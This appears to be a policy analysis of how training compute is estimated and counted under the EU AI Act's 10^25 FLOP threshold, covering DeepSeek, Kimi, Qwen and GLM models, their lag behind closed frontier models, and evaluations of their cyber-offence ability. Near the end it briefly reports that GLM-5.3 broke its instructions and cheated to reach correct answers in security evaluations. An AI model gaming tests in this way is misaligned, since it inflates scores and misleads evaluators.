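When a developer publishes neither token counts nor chip-hours, outsiders have to estimate compute from weaker evidence. Epoch AI has made the most systematic attempt. It searched recent releases, leaderboards and popular downloads for models that might have crossed 10^25 FLOP, and judged 33 to be at or above that threshold. It judged another 22 to be probably below it but could not rule them out.

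Of the 33 models that Epoch AI placed above 10^25 FLOP, only nine have estimates labeled "high-precision", including Llama 3.1 405B. Another 14 have low-precision estimates, and ten have speculative ones. The speculative group includes OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Epoch AI placed above the threshold largely because of their performance and their developers' resources. None of the 33 is a DeepSeek, Moonshot or Qwen model.

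The list also dates from mid-2025, so it predates every 2026 model discussed here. Its newest language models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, are from May 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, by the start of 2027. If that projection is even roughly right, the number above 10^25 must now be far higher than 33. Epoch AI also counts training runs instead of releases, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, count as one model.

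Epoch AI estimated the training compute of many closed language models from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve relating compute to score for models with known training compute, then used the curve to estimate a new model's compute from its score. It took the median of these estimates across benchmarks. It excluded older, less efficient models from the fit and did not apply the method to reasoning models, whose scores depend heavily on how long they work on an answer.

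To test the method, Epoch AI held out models whose training compute it knew and estimated their compute. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. In two of the seven comparisons it published, the estimate fell on the wrong side of 10^25 FLOP, and both times it was too high. Qwen2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, and a model in the Llama 3 family used 6.3 × 10^24 but was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25.

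The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of V3 and the only mixture-of-experts model in the test. It used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 4.6 × 10^24. One model is weak evidence, but an overestimate is what one would expect, because the curve shows how much compute a typical developer in the reference group needed to reach a given score. The method will therefore overestimate compute for a developer that needed less. The same proportional error for DeepSeek-V3 would have put it at 1.5 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

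This casts some doubt on the Chinese entries in the list that are based on scores. Epoch AI's low-precision estimate for GLM-4-Plus, an earlier model from the company now called Z.ai, is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula gives about an eighth of that for GLM-4.5. Z.ai may have cut its compute that sharply when it changed designs, but it seems at least as likely that the estimate for the older model is too high.

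### Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8

Benchmark scores are therefore little help with the two largest open-weight models of 2026. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, but Moonshot has not disclosed the number of training tokens, the number or type of chips, or the hours they ran, according to Tencent Tech's article on the pre-training of *Kimi K3*. The name of the Alibaba Qwen team's flagship, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, includes its size, and NVIDIA (2026), which offers its own version of the model for download, confirms that it has 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active. Its token count is also uncertain.

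Kimi K3 would reach the threshold at 16.0 trillion training tokens, and Qwen3.8 at 17.5 trillion. Some other developers' token budgets are larger than these figures and some are smaller. The next table shows the training compute each budget would imply, in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

| Token budget of | Tokens | Kimi K3 would have used | Qwen3.8 would have used |
|---|---|---|---|
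| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 18 trillion | 11.2 | 10.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 23 trillion | 14.4 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 20.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 22.5 | 20.5 |

*Motif 3* (2026) describes the model with the lowest compute budget. Its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, can merge several words into one token, so its 12.5 trillion training tokens cover as much text as more than 15 trillion would with the other tokenizers its developers tried. Training compute depends on the number of tokens, not words, so this tokenizer reduces the compute needed to train on the same text by a sixth or more. A developer could use this reduction to train a larger model while staying below the threshold.

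The evidence points fairly clearly to a total above 10^25 FLOP for Qwen3.8. Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5 in 2024, which would be just enough to put Qwen3.8 over the threshold, and then doubled that for Qwen3. To stay below the threshold, Alibaba would have had to train Qwen3.8, its largest open-weight model, on less than half as much text as its 2025 predecessor.

It is less clear whether Kimi K3 crossed the threshold, because Moonshot used only 15.5 trillion tokens for K2. The same number for K3 would give 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the threshold. But the formula undercounts the compute used for attention. Its total was 11% too low for DeepSeek-V3, and a shortfall of 4% would be enough to put K3 above the threshold. The shortfall may be smaller for K3 than for DeepSeek-V3, since about three quarters of K3's layers use a form of attention that needs less compute. Moonshot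 also had more data by the time it trained K3, having trained K2.5 on roughly another 15 trillion tokens.

The ratio of training tokens to active parameters also suggests that Kimi K3 exceeded 10^25 FLOP. K3 would have reached that threshold at about 154 tokens per active parameter, while the mixture-of-experts models in the first table range from 400 for DeepSeek-V3 to almost 2,500 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At DeepSeek-V3's ratio, K3 would have needed 42 trillion tokens and 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. However, developers choose this ratio, so K3's could be lower. Very large models tend to have lower ratios because good text is limited, and Llama 3.1 405B had a ratio of only 39.

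Moonshot's claim that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 isn't enough to determine K3's training compute. As codepointer explains, the figure compares the compute that the two recipes need to reach the same loss. K3's recipe would need about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to match K2, but Moonshot presumably built a model almost three times K2's size to outperform it, which would take more compute.

Reports about Moonshot's hardware are consistent with either answer. Tencent Tech's article suggests that the company had several thousand chips of the H100's generation or the equivalent. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, relays a US government statement that Moonshot had bought systems with newer Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds. On 5,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, for example, a run of 10^25 FLOP would last about 58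 days, and a run on 33 trillion tokens, the number used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would last about 120 days. Both are realistic lengths for a flagship training run.

Counting only pre-training compute, Qwen3.8 is very probably above the threshold and Kimi K3 probably is, though K3 would be roughly at the threshold, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, if it was trained on about as many tokens as K2. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and the Flash models are clearly below it. The first four would exceed it only if their developers had used at least twice as many tokens as they reported.

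## What else does the law count besides pre-training?

Recital 111 of the AI Act gives three examples of activities that count toward a model's cumulative training compute: pre-training, generating synthetic data (text written by a model) and fine-tuning. For most of the efficient open-weight models, including the last two makes no legal difference. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so adding much more than 3% to that takes the total past 10^25.

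### The Commission's counting rules

An annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explains how to count compute. As a general rule, a provider should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Compute that directly updates the model's parameters always counts, including in post-training. The annex also gives examples of compute that counts and compute that doesn't.

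| Activity | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training the model itself | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights went into the new one, by merging or as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from (distillation) | No |
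| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during post-training | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training on it if the developer discards most of the samples. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best ten, and has to count the compute for all 100. Generating a token takes a forward pass, which is about two operations per active parameter, while training on it takes six. If the developer keeps one sample in ten, each token kept takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate, more than three times the compute needed to train a model of the same size on it.

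The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. Read literally, the exemption also covers a developer that publishes its own synthetic data, so the developer could leave out the compute used to make it.

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run begins as part of the same model, even after release. DeepSeek-R1's training compute therefore includes the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, and Kimi K2.5's includes the compute used to pre-train Kimi K2. Later updates add to the total, so a model that launches below the threshold can cross it. The Commission considers an unrelated company that modifies the model to be a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

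These rules are still current. The page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) has the text of 18 July 2025, and there seems to have been no revision by early December 2026. The Commission warned that its list of exclusions may change as the technology develops.

### Two methods and a 30% margin

Providers may estimate compute from the hardware they used or from the model's architecture, the same two methods that outsiders use. The annex gives the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, but only for some dense models, and it defines the parameters as the total number. Applied to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this formula would give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 30 times the threshold. The Commission's general rule for neural networks avoids this overcount because it multiplies the number of passes by the operations performed in each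 pass, and experts that the router skips perform none. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) state in *Training Compute Thresholds* that only the active parameters go into the formula for a mixture-of-experts model. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

A provider's estimate must, in the provider's best judgement, be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If DeepSeek reported 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for V4-Pro, the true total could be between 6.8 × 10^24 and 1.26 × 10^25. The margin allows for uncertainty, especially in estimates made before training ends. It doesn't raise the threshold, which Article 51(2) applies to the actual amount of computation. Still, a provider could follow the guidelines in good faith, document its assumptions, and report a figure below 10^25 for a model that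 is actually above it.

The choice of estimation method can also change the result by more than 3%. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of hardware-based and architecture-based estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that providers report both estimates and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If V4-Pro's hardware-based estimate were 1.4 times its architecture-based estimate, the geometric mean would be 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP.

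Even within the architecture-based method, whether V4-Pro crosses the threshold could depend on how detailed the count is. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more, from a detailed count that includes all of the attention step. An increase of only half that percentage would put V4-Pro over the threshold, although the increase would be smaller for a model whose attention uses less compute than Llama's.

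### DeepSeek-V4-Pro's specialists

V4-Pro's pre-training compute is about 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP below the threshold. The model has 49 billion active parameters, so DeepSeek would reach the threshold by training it on another 1.0 trillion tokens or having it generate 3.0 trillion. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then learns from both the good and bad ones. Each token therefore uses compute for both generation and training, so about 760 billion tokens would be enough.

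DeepSeek's post-training makes the count harder because the company trained separate specialist models and then distilled them into one. These specialists are complete models, unlike the experts inside a mixture-of-experts layer. The compute used to train them clearly contributed to the final model's capabilities, so the general rule would include it. But the specialists are also parent models in a distillation, and the Commission says providers need not count the compute used to train parent models.

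For the 10^25 threshold, the exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". This seems to settle the matter in DeepSeek's favour, even if its specialists aren't separate from V4-Pro. One could argue that they aren't, because the same provider built them from the same pre-training run and the Commission treats such work as part of one model's lifecycle. A law firm's reading, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), leans towards that view for the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, where it counts a distilled version of a larger model as general-purpose if the larger one did.

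The exclusion covers training the parents but not running them. If the final model wrote practice answers and the specialists graded them token by token, the writing, the grading and the resulting updates would all fall under the general rule. With one specialist grading each token, that comes to ten operations per active parameter per token, and about 610 billion tokens would close the gap. Erben and colleagues reach the same result by their own rules, which would count the compute a frozen teacher uses when it only produces outputs for another model to learn from.

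The legal total also depends on which weights the final model started from. If DeepSeek started it from one of the specialists, that specialist's training counts, because the new model contains its weights. If DeepSeek had instead averaged the specialists' weights, the training of all of them would count. Two developers could therefore combine the same specialists into similar models and have different legal totals.

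### How much post-training adds

Published figures for post-training vary widely. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on example answers took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Citing an estimate by Erdil, they put DeepSeek-R1's post-training at about 20% of its total compute, or a quarter of its pre-training compute. The same split would put V4-Pro's total at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would then cross the threshold if just an eighth of its post-training compute counted. It could therefore be over the threshold even if the specialists took most of that compute and DeepSeek excluded all of them from its count.

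DeepSeek's own figure for R1 is much lower. In *Nature* in September 2025, the company reported using 147,000 hours on H800 chips, about 5.5% of the hours it had used to pre-train V3. R1-Zero, an experimental model whose outputs DeepSeek used in preparing R1's training data, accounted for 101,000 of those hours. Without R1-Zero, the share falls to 1.7%. If V4-Pro's post-training had the same proportions, and if FLOP were exactly proportional to chip-hours, V4-Pro's total would be 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP with the parent model and 9.9 × 10^24 without it. The compute presumption would then apply only if the parent model's compute counts.

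V4-Pro is more likely above the threshold than below it. Attention, reinforcement learning and private synthetic data could each add 3%, and nothing obvious would lower the total. But confirming this would require DeepSeek's records, and a provider that wanted to stay below the threshold could defend a figure of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP under the current guidelines.

The same additions leave the earlier models far below the threshold. The table assumes that post-training took 20% of each model's total budget, the higher of the two estimates for R1.

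| Model | Pre-training, 10^24 FLOP | With post-training, 10^24 FLOP | Additions needed to reach 10^25, as a share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 204% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 230% |
| GLM-4.5 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 126% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4.8 | 5.9 | 110% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 | 3.1 | 301% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 | 12.1 | 3% |

To reach the threshold, R1 and K2 would have needed additional compute of more than twice what their pre-training used. K2.5 is closer to the threshold, and a few more rounds of training like the one that produced it would take the K2 line over. Counting compute beyond pre-training also strengthens the case that Kimi K3 is above the threshold, even if Moonshot trained it on no more text than K2.

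### When a provider has to notify

The two-week deadline in Article 52(1) runs from the moment a provider meets the threshold or learns that it will. Erben and colleagues examined when a developer can be said to know this. Three to twelve months before training, a developer knows roughly how many chips it will have, but its compute estimates are very uncertain. Small-scale experiments two to six weeks before training give better estimates. Erben and colleagues recommend notification when the developer commits its resources to the run, a few days to two weeks before training starts, because by then the estimate is good and the developer has not yet used most of the compute.

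That works well for a model planned at three times the threshold. In V4-Pro's case, the answer depends on post-training, which a developer may not have planned in detail. But the advance estimate that the Commission expects has to include post-training, and a provider must notify if it can reasonably foresee that it is likely to exceed the threshold. A developer planning to use 97% of the limit on pre-training alone would find it hard to argue that it could not foresee this, unless it was relying on the exclusion for parent models.

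Providers notify the European Commission through EU SEND, a secure system that the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page directs them to. If a provider whose model meets the condition fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model and fine the provider.

### Distillation from another company's model

A developer can also distil a model it doesn't own, by collecting answers from a competitor's paid service and training on them. American companies have accused Chinese developers of doing this without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic said that fraudulent accounts it had traced to Moonshot had made more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models, and that those it had traced to DeepSeek had made more than 150,000. US House committees issued a finding on distillation in November 2026.

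If the accusations are right, part of the capability of these models comes from compute that somebody else paid for. The rules leave out most of that compute, because a provider need not count the training of the parent model, whoever owns it. But the rule on private synthetic data does seem to apply, since the Commission includes the forward passes that generated the data without specifying who must have run them. On the plain wording, a developer that trains on answers from a competitor's model has to count the compute used to generate those answers.

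In practice it can't do so precisely, because the owners of the leading closed models don't disclose how many parameters are active. A developer that obtained the answers in breach of the owner's terms also has a strong reason to leave them out, since documenting them would amount to admitting the breach.

The amounts of compute are small in any case. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot produced 10,000 tokens, and the model writing them had a trillion active parameters (a generous assumption), generating them would have taken 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.7% of the threshold. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 0.03%. To bring R1 from 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP up to the threshold, DeepSeek would have had to collect almost 3 trillion tokens, a fifth as much text as it used to pre-train V3.

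A small amount of data can still change what a model can do. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a standard test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data. The fine-tuning used about 2% as much compute as the model's original training. They add that such small models still seem less flexible than larger ones across different kinds of reasoning. This suggests that distillation can greatly improve particular skills, such as mathematics or coding, but is a less convincing explanation for strong results on a wide range of tasks. Mixture-of-experts designs also save compute in controlled experiments where every model trains on the same data.

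### Should synthetic data count at all?

The practical objection to counting synthetic data is that nobody can trace it reliably. A training set may contain text from dozens of models, some of it scraped from the web, and an auditor can't easily tell which passages a model wrote, let alone which model. Erben and colleagues accept this objection. They would exclude synthetic data that a developer could reuse to train any other model, just as they would exclude the production of an ordinary dataset, but they acknowledge that Recital 111 lists synthetic data among the things that count.

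In their view, even if every developer published the training compute of every model it had used to generate training data, a regulator would have no way to work out what share of that compute to attribute to the new model. Counting all of it would add a frontier model's entire training compute to the total for any model trained on a few thousand of the frontier model's answers.

Erben and colleagues argue that other kinds of compute should count by default. Under their test, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on that model's current state and would lose its value elsewhere. The second condition covers the games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself to learn Go. Choosing a move by searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and learning from that move took about 10^11 FLOP.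 A rule that counted only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the total.

Their main reason for a broad default is that training methods change faster than legislation. A list of specific techniques would need constant revision, and any gap in it would give developers an incentive to choose designs that formally comply but use just as much compute. The exclusion for parent models could be used this way, because a developer near the threshold can move work out of the final model and into its specialists. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek chose its method for that reason.

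Counting all compute could also discourage developers from merging separately trained models, a useful technique, because merging adds their compute together but improves capabilities much less. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base of merged models once and add only the compute unique to each. They would also let providers skip detailed tracking of activities that together take less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. This exemption is sensible for a threshold meant to separate models by factors of ten, but it would cover the activities that determine whether V4-Pro exceeds the threshold.

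### Checking a declared figure

The easiest check is to compare a provider's hardware-based and architecture-based compute estimates, and energy use gives a third estimate. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of misreporting, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. If DeepSeek-V3's true total were above 10^25 FLOP, the company would have had to understate its compute by a factor of three to reach the figures it declared. A careful comparison might reveal an understatement that large, but no comparison of this kind can detect one of 3%.

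All these figures come from the provider. Cloud companies could supply independent figures, since they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and EU law gives the Commission no clear right to those records. If a developer owns its chips, there is no cloud company to supply them. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers could voluntarily share the records as proof of compliance.

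They also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This test would also cast suspicion on efficient models whose developers had declared their compute honestly, as Epoch AI's overestimate for DeepSeek-V2 shows. A regulator could use it to decide which developers to question, but not to determine how much compute they actually used.

The Act's open-source exemption makes documentation a weaker safeguard for open-weight models than for closed ones. A developer that believes its model falls just under 10^25 FLOP can conclude that it doesn't need to prepare the technical documentation that would prove the model is below the threshold. The Commission can still request information under Article 91. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026,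 with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, a measure that Erben and colleagues recommended.

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. It expects to use its formal powers when these fall short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. For V4-Pro, the Office would need to ask how many tokens DeepSeek generated and trained on after pre-training, and which weights the final model started from.

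## How close to the frontier are these models?

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so an efficient open-weight model has them only if it is close enough to the leaders. The broadest measure of that distance is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The index estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, because testers run different models on different benchmarks and a plain average would overrate a model tested mostly on easy ones.

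The scale is arbitrary: Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, one point equals a little under four weeks of progress.

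### DeepSeek-V3, R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 at release

The table compares six open-weight models with the best closed model available on the day each open model came out. All the closed models are OpenAI's. The last column gives the time since a closed model first scored higher than the open one. The gaps come from unrounded scores.

| Open-weight model | Released | Score | Best closed model at the time | Gap in points | Months behind |
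|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 | o1, 142.3 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (update) | 24 March 2025 | 136.5 | o1, 142.3 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 29 April 2025 | 139.3 | o3, 146.8 | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 12 July 2025 | 140.4 | o3-pro, 148.8 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.3 | o3-pro, 148.8 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.0 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

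DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the frontier, and the margins of error of its score and o1's overlap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses, very loosely, that o1 took ten times as much training compute as R1. The compute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, is firmer. A later version of Epoch AI's index lists that model at 142.0 points and 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and an R1 update released three months later at 142.2 points and 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The two models have almost the same score, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet is above the EU threshold.

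How close DeepSeek-V3 was to the frontier depends on the comparison. The original December 2024 version scores 133 in the later index, about four points above November's GPT-4o but about nine points below o1, which OpenAI had released nine days before V3. The March 2025 update of V3 was within a point of GPT-4.5, a large closed model that OpenAI released in February 2025 and that, like V3, doesn't reason at length. Kimi K2 also answers without long reasoning, and it scored about three points higher than GPT-4.5. The lack of long reasoning probably explains much of Kimi K2's gap to o3-pro.

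Small differences in score can greatly change the lag for a single model. V3's lag is 3.2 months only because it beat o1-mini, released in September 2024, by 0.07 points. If o1-mini had scored 0.1 points higher, V3's lag would be over six months.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months and 8 points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11 points. However, at a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months of progress rather than four.

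Most of that discrepancy comes from the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It recalculates the index on many random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. If the open model must instead have the higher actual score, the average lag in 2026 rises to six months. Four months is therefore how long open models take to become plausibly equal to a former leader, while six months is closer to what most people would mean by catching up.

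The measured lag also depends on when the models are compared. Epoch AI averages over every day, including the weeks when the best open model is already ageing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag on release day, using a different composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By this measure, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was only 3.4 months behind, because it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a score of 51. By then, however, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

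Estimates of the gap depend most on the choice of benchmarks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Department of Commerce, put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. DeepSeek's own benchmark results implied about two months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a range of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

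Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may eventually trail by up to nine months, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Epoch AI also thought in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because American companies were building data centres faster than Chinese companies could get chips.

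### Results on unpublished tests

CAISI ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It fixed the list before seeing the results. To combine them, it borrowed a method from school testing in which each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and

probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

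A model solves a task half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI then converts capability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800, close to GPT-5's level, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) repeated most of the tests on GLM-5.2. The table gives results from both evaluations, including those for GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller closed model that scored slightly below V4-Pro overall.

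| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: science questions, public | 90% | 91% | 87% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: mathematics, public | 97% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: software repairs, public | 74% | 75% | 73% | 81% |
| PortBench: rewriting software in another language, not public | 44% | 42% | 41% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: security puzzles, public | 32% | 39% | 32% | 71% |
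| ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles, semi-private | 46% | no result | no result | 79% |

The science and mathematics tests are now too easy to separate these models, so the two software tests are more useful. GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, and the secret one, while V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 both scored at least 30 points lower on the secret test. Epoch AI thinks that open developers probably tune their models harder to public benchmarks, and these results fit that explanation. But GPT-5.4 mini, a closed American model, also dropped 32 points. The drop may partly reflect a weakness of smaller or cheaper models on unfamiliar work, whoever trained them. Either way, relying on SWE-Bench Verified alone would lead someone to badly underestimate how far V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 are behind GPT-5.5.

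GLM-5.2 performed better than V4-Pro overall. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of two much newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6, which got 60%.

CAISI had already found in 2025 that the gap varied by subject. In September it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Two months later it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems (93% to 92%) and almost equalled it on a broad test of knowledge. But Kimi scored 40% on Cybench, a set of security challenges, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

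The US government presented the first of these evaluations as proof that American AI dominates, so CAISI has an interest in the outcome. Its results for V4-Pro are still more informative than DeepSeek's, because it chose the tests in advance and kept some of them secret. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond to check that it had set the model up correctly.

### The best open models in autumn 2026

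Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain comes from post-training. The model improved by 50% on Z.ai's own coding benchmark. Z.ai also found that it had new cybersecurity skills. KrASIA reports that the company attributes these skills to more reinforcement learning and to practice on longer, more diverse programming tasks.

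Independent tests from the autumn show a lag of just over half a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months in September on a test of visual and spatial reasoning, in which models interpreted photographs of half-built furniture. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on a version of the Capabilities Index made up of cyber benchmarks, matched the closed frontier's level from six to seven months earlier.

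### Cyber offence

Cyber offence is the dangerous capability with the most evidence about open models. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. The tasks range from some within reach of a data analyst to others that require more than ten years of security experience. The model has to attack each network from start to finish without help. One network, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

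On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro like one released five months earlier. Both did worse on the long attacks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro got less far than a model seven months older that was not the leading model even when it was new. UK AISI can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked security skills or because they lost track of a long task. It had measured lags of six to ten months for open models from early and mid-2025, so the gap had narrowed, although two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were recent and unusually large advances.

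Open models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the comparable Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Kimi K3 did better than either. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports its results on two tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models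 completed it in six and seven.

GLM-5.3 went further, and Z.ai was the first to warn about it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. By Z.ai's account, GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores on benchmarks for building exploits, programs that use a security flaw. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to build exploits had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each.

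The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in some evaluations (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Cheating can make a model's score overstate its skill unless testers check how it got its answers.

Estimates of how close GLM-5.3 came to the frontier differ. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, likened it to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too risky for general release five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In November, two US House committees, including Homeland Security, relied on this report when they concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cyber. Barry's estimate puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier, level with models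 from January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Both findings could be right if GLM-5.3 is better at building exploits than at security work in general, and Z.ai reports its largest gains in exploitation.

### With and without safeguards

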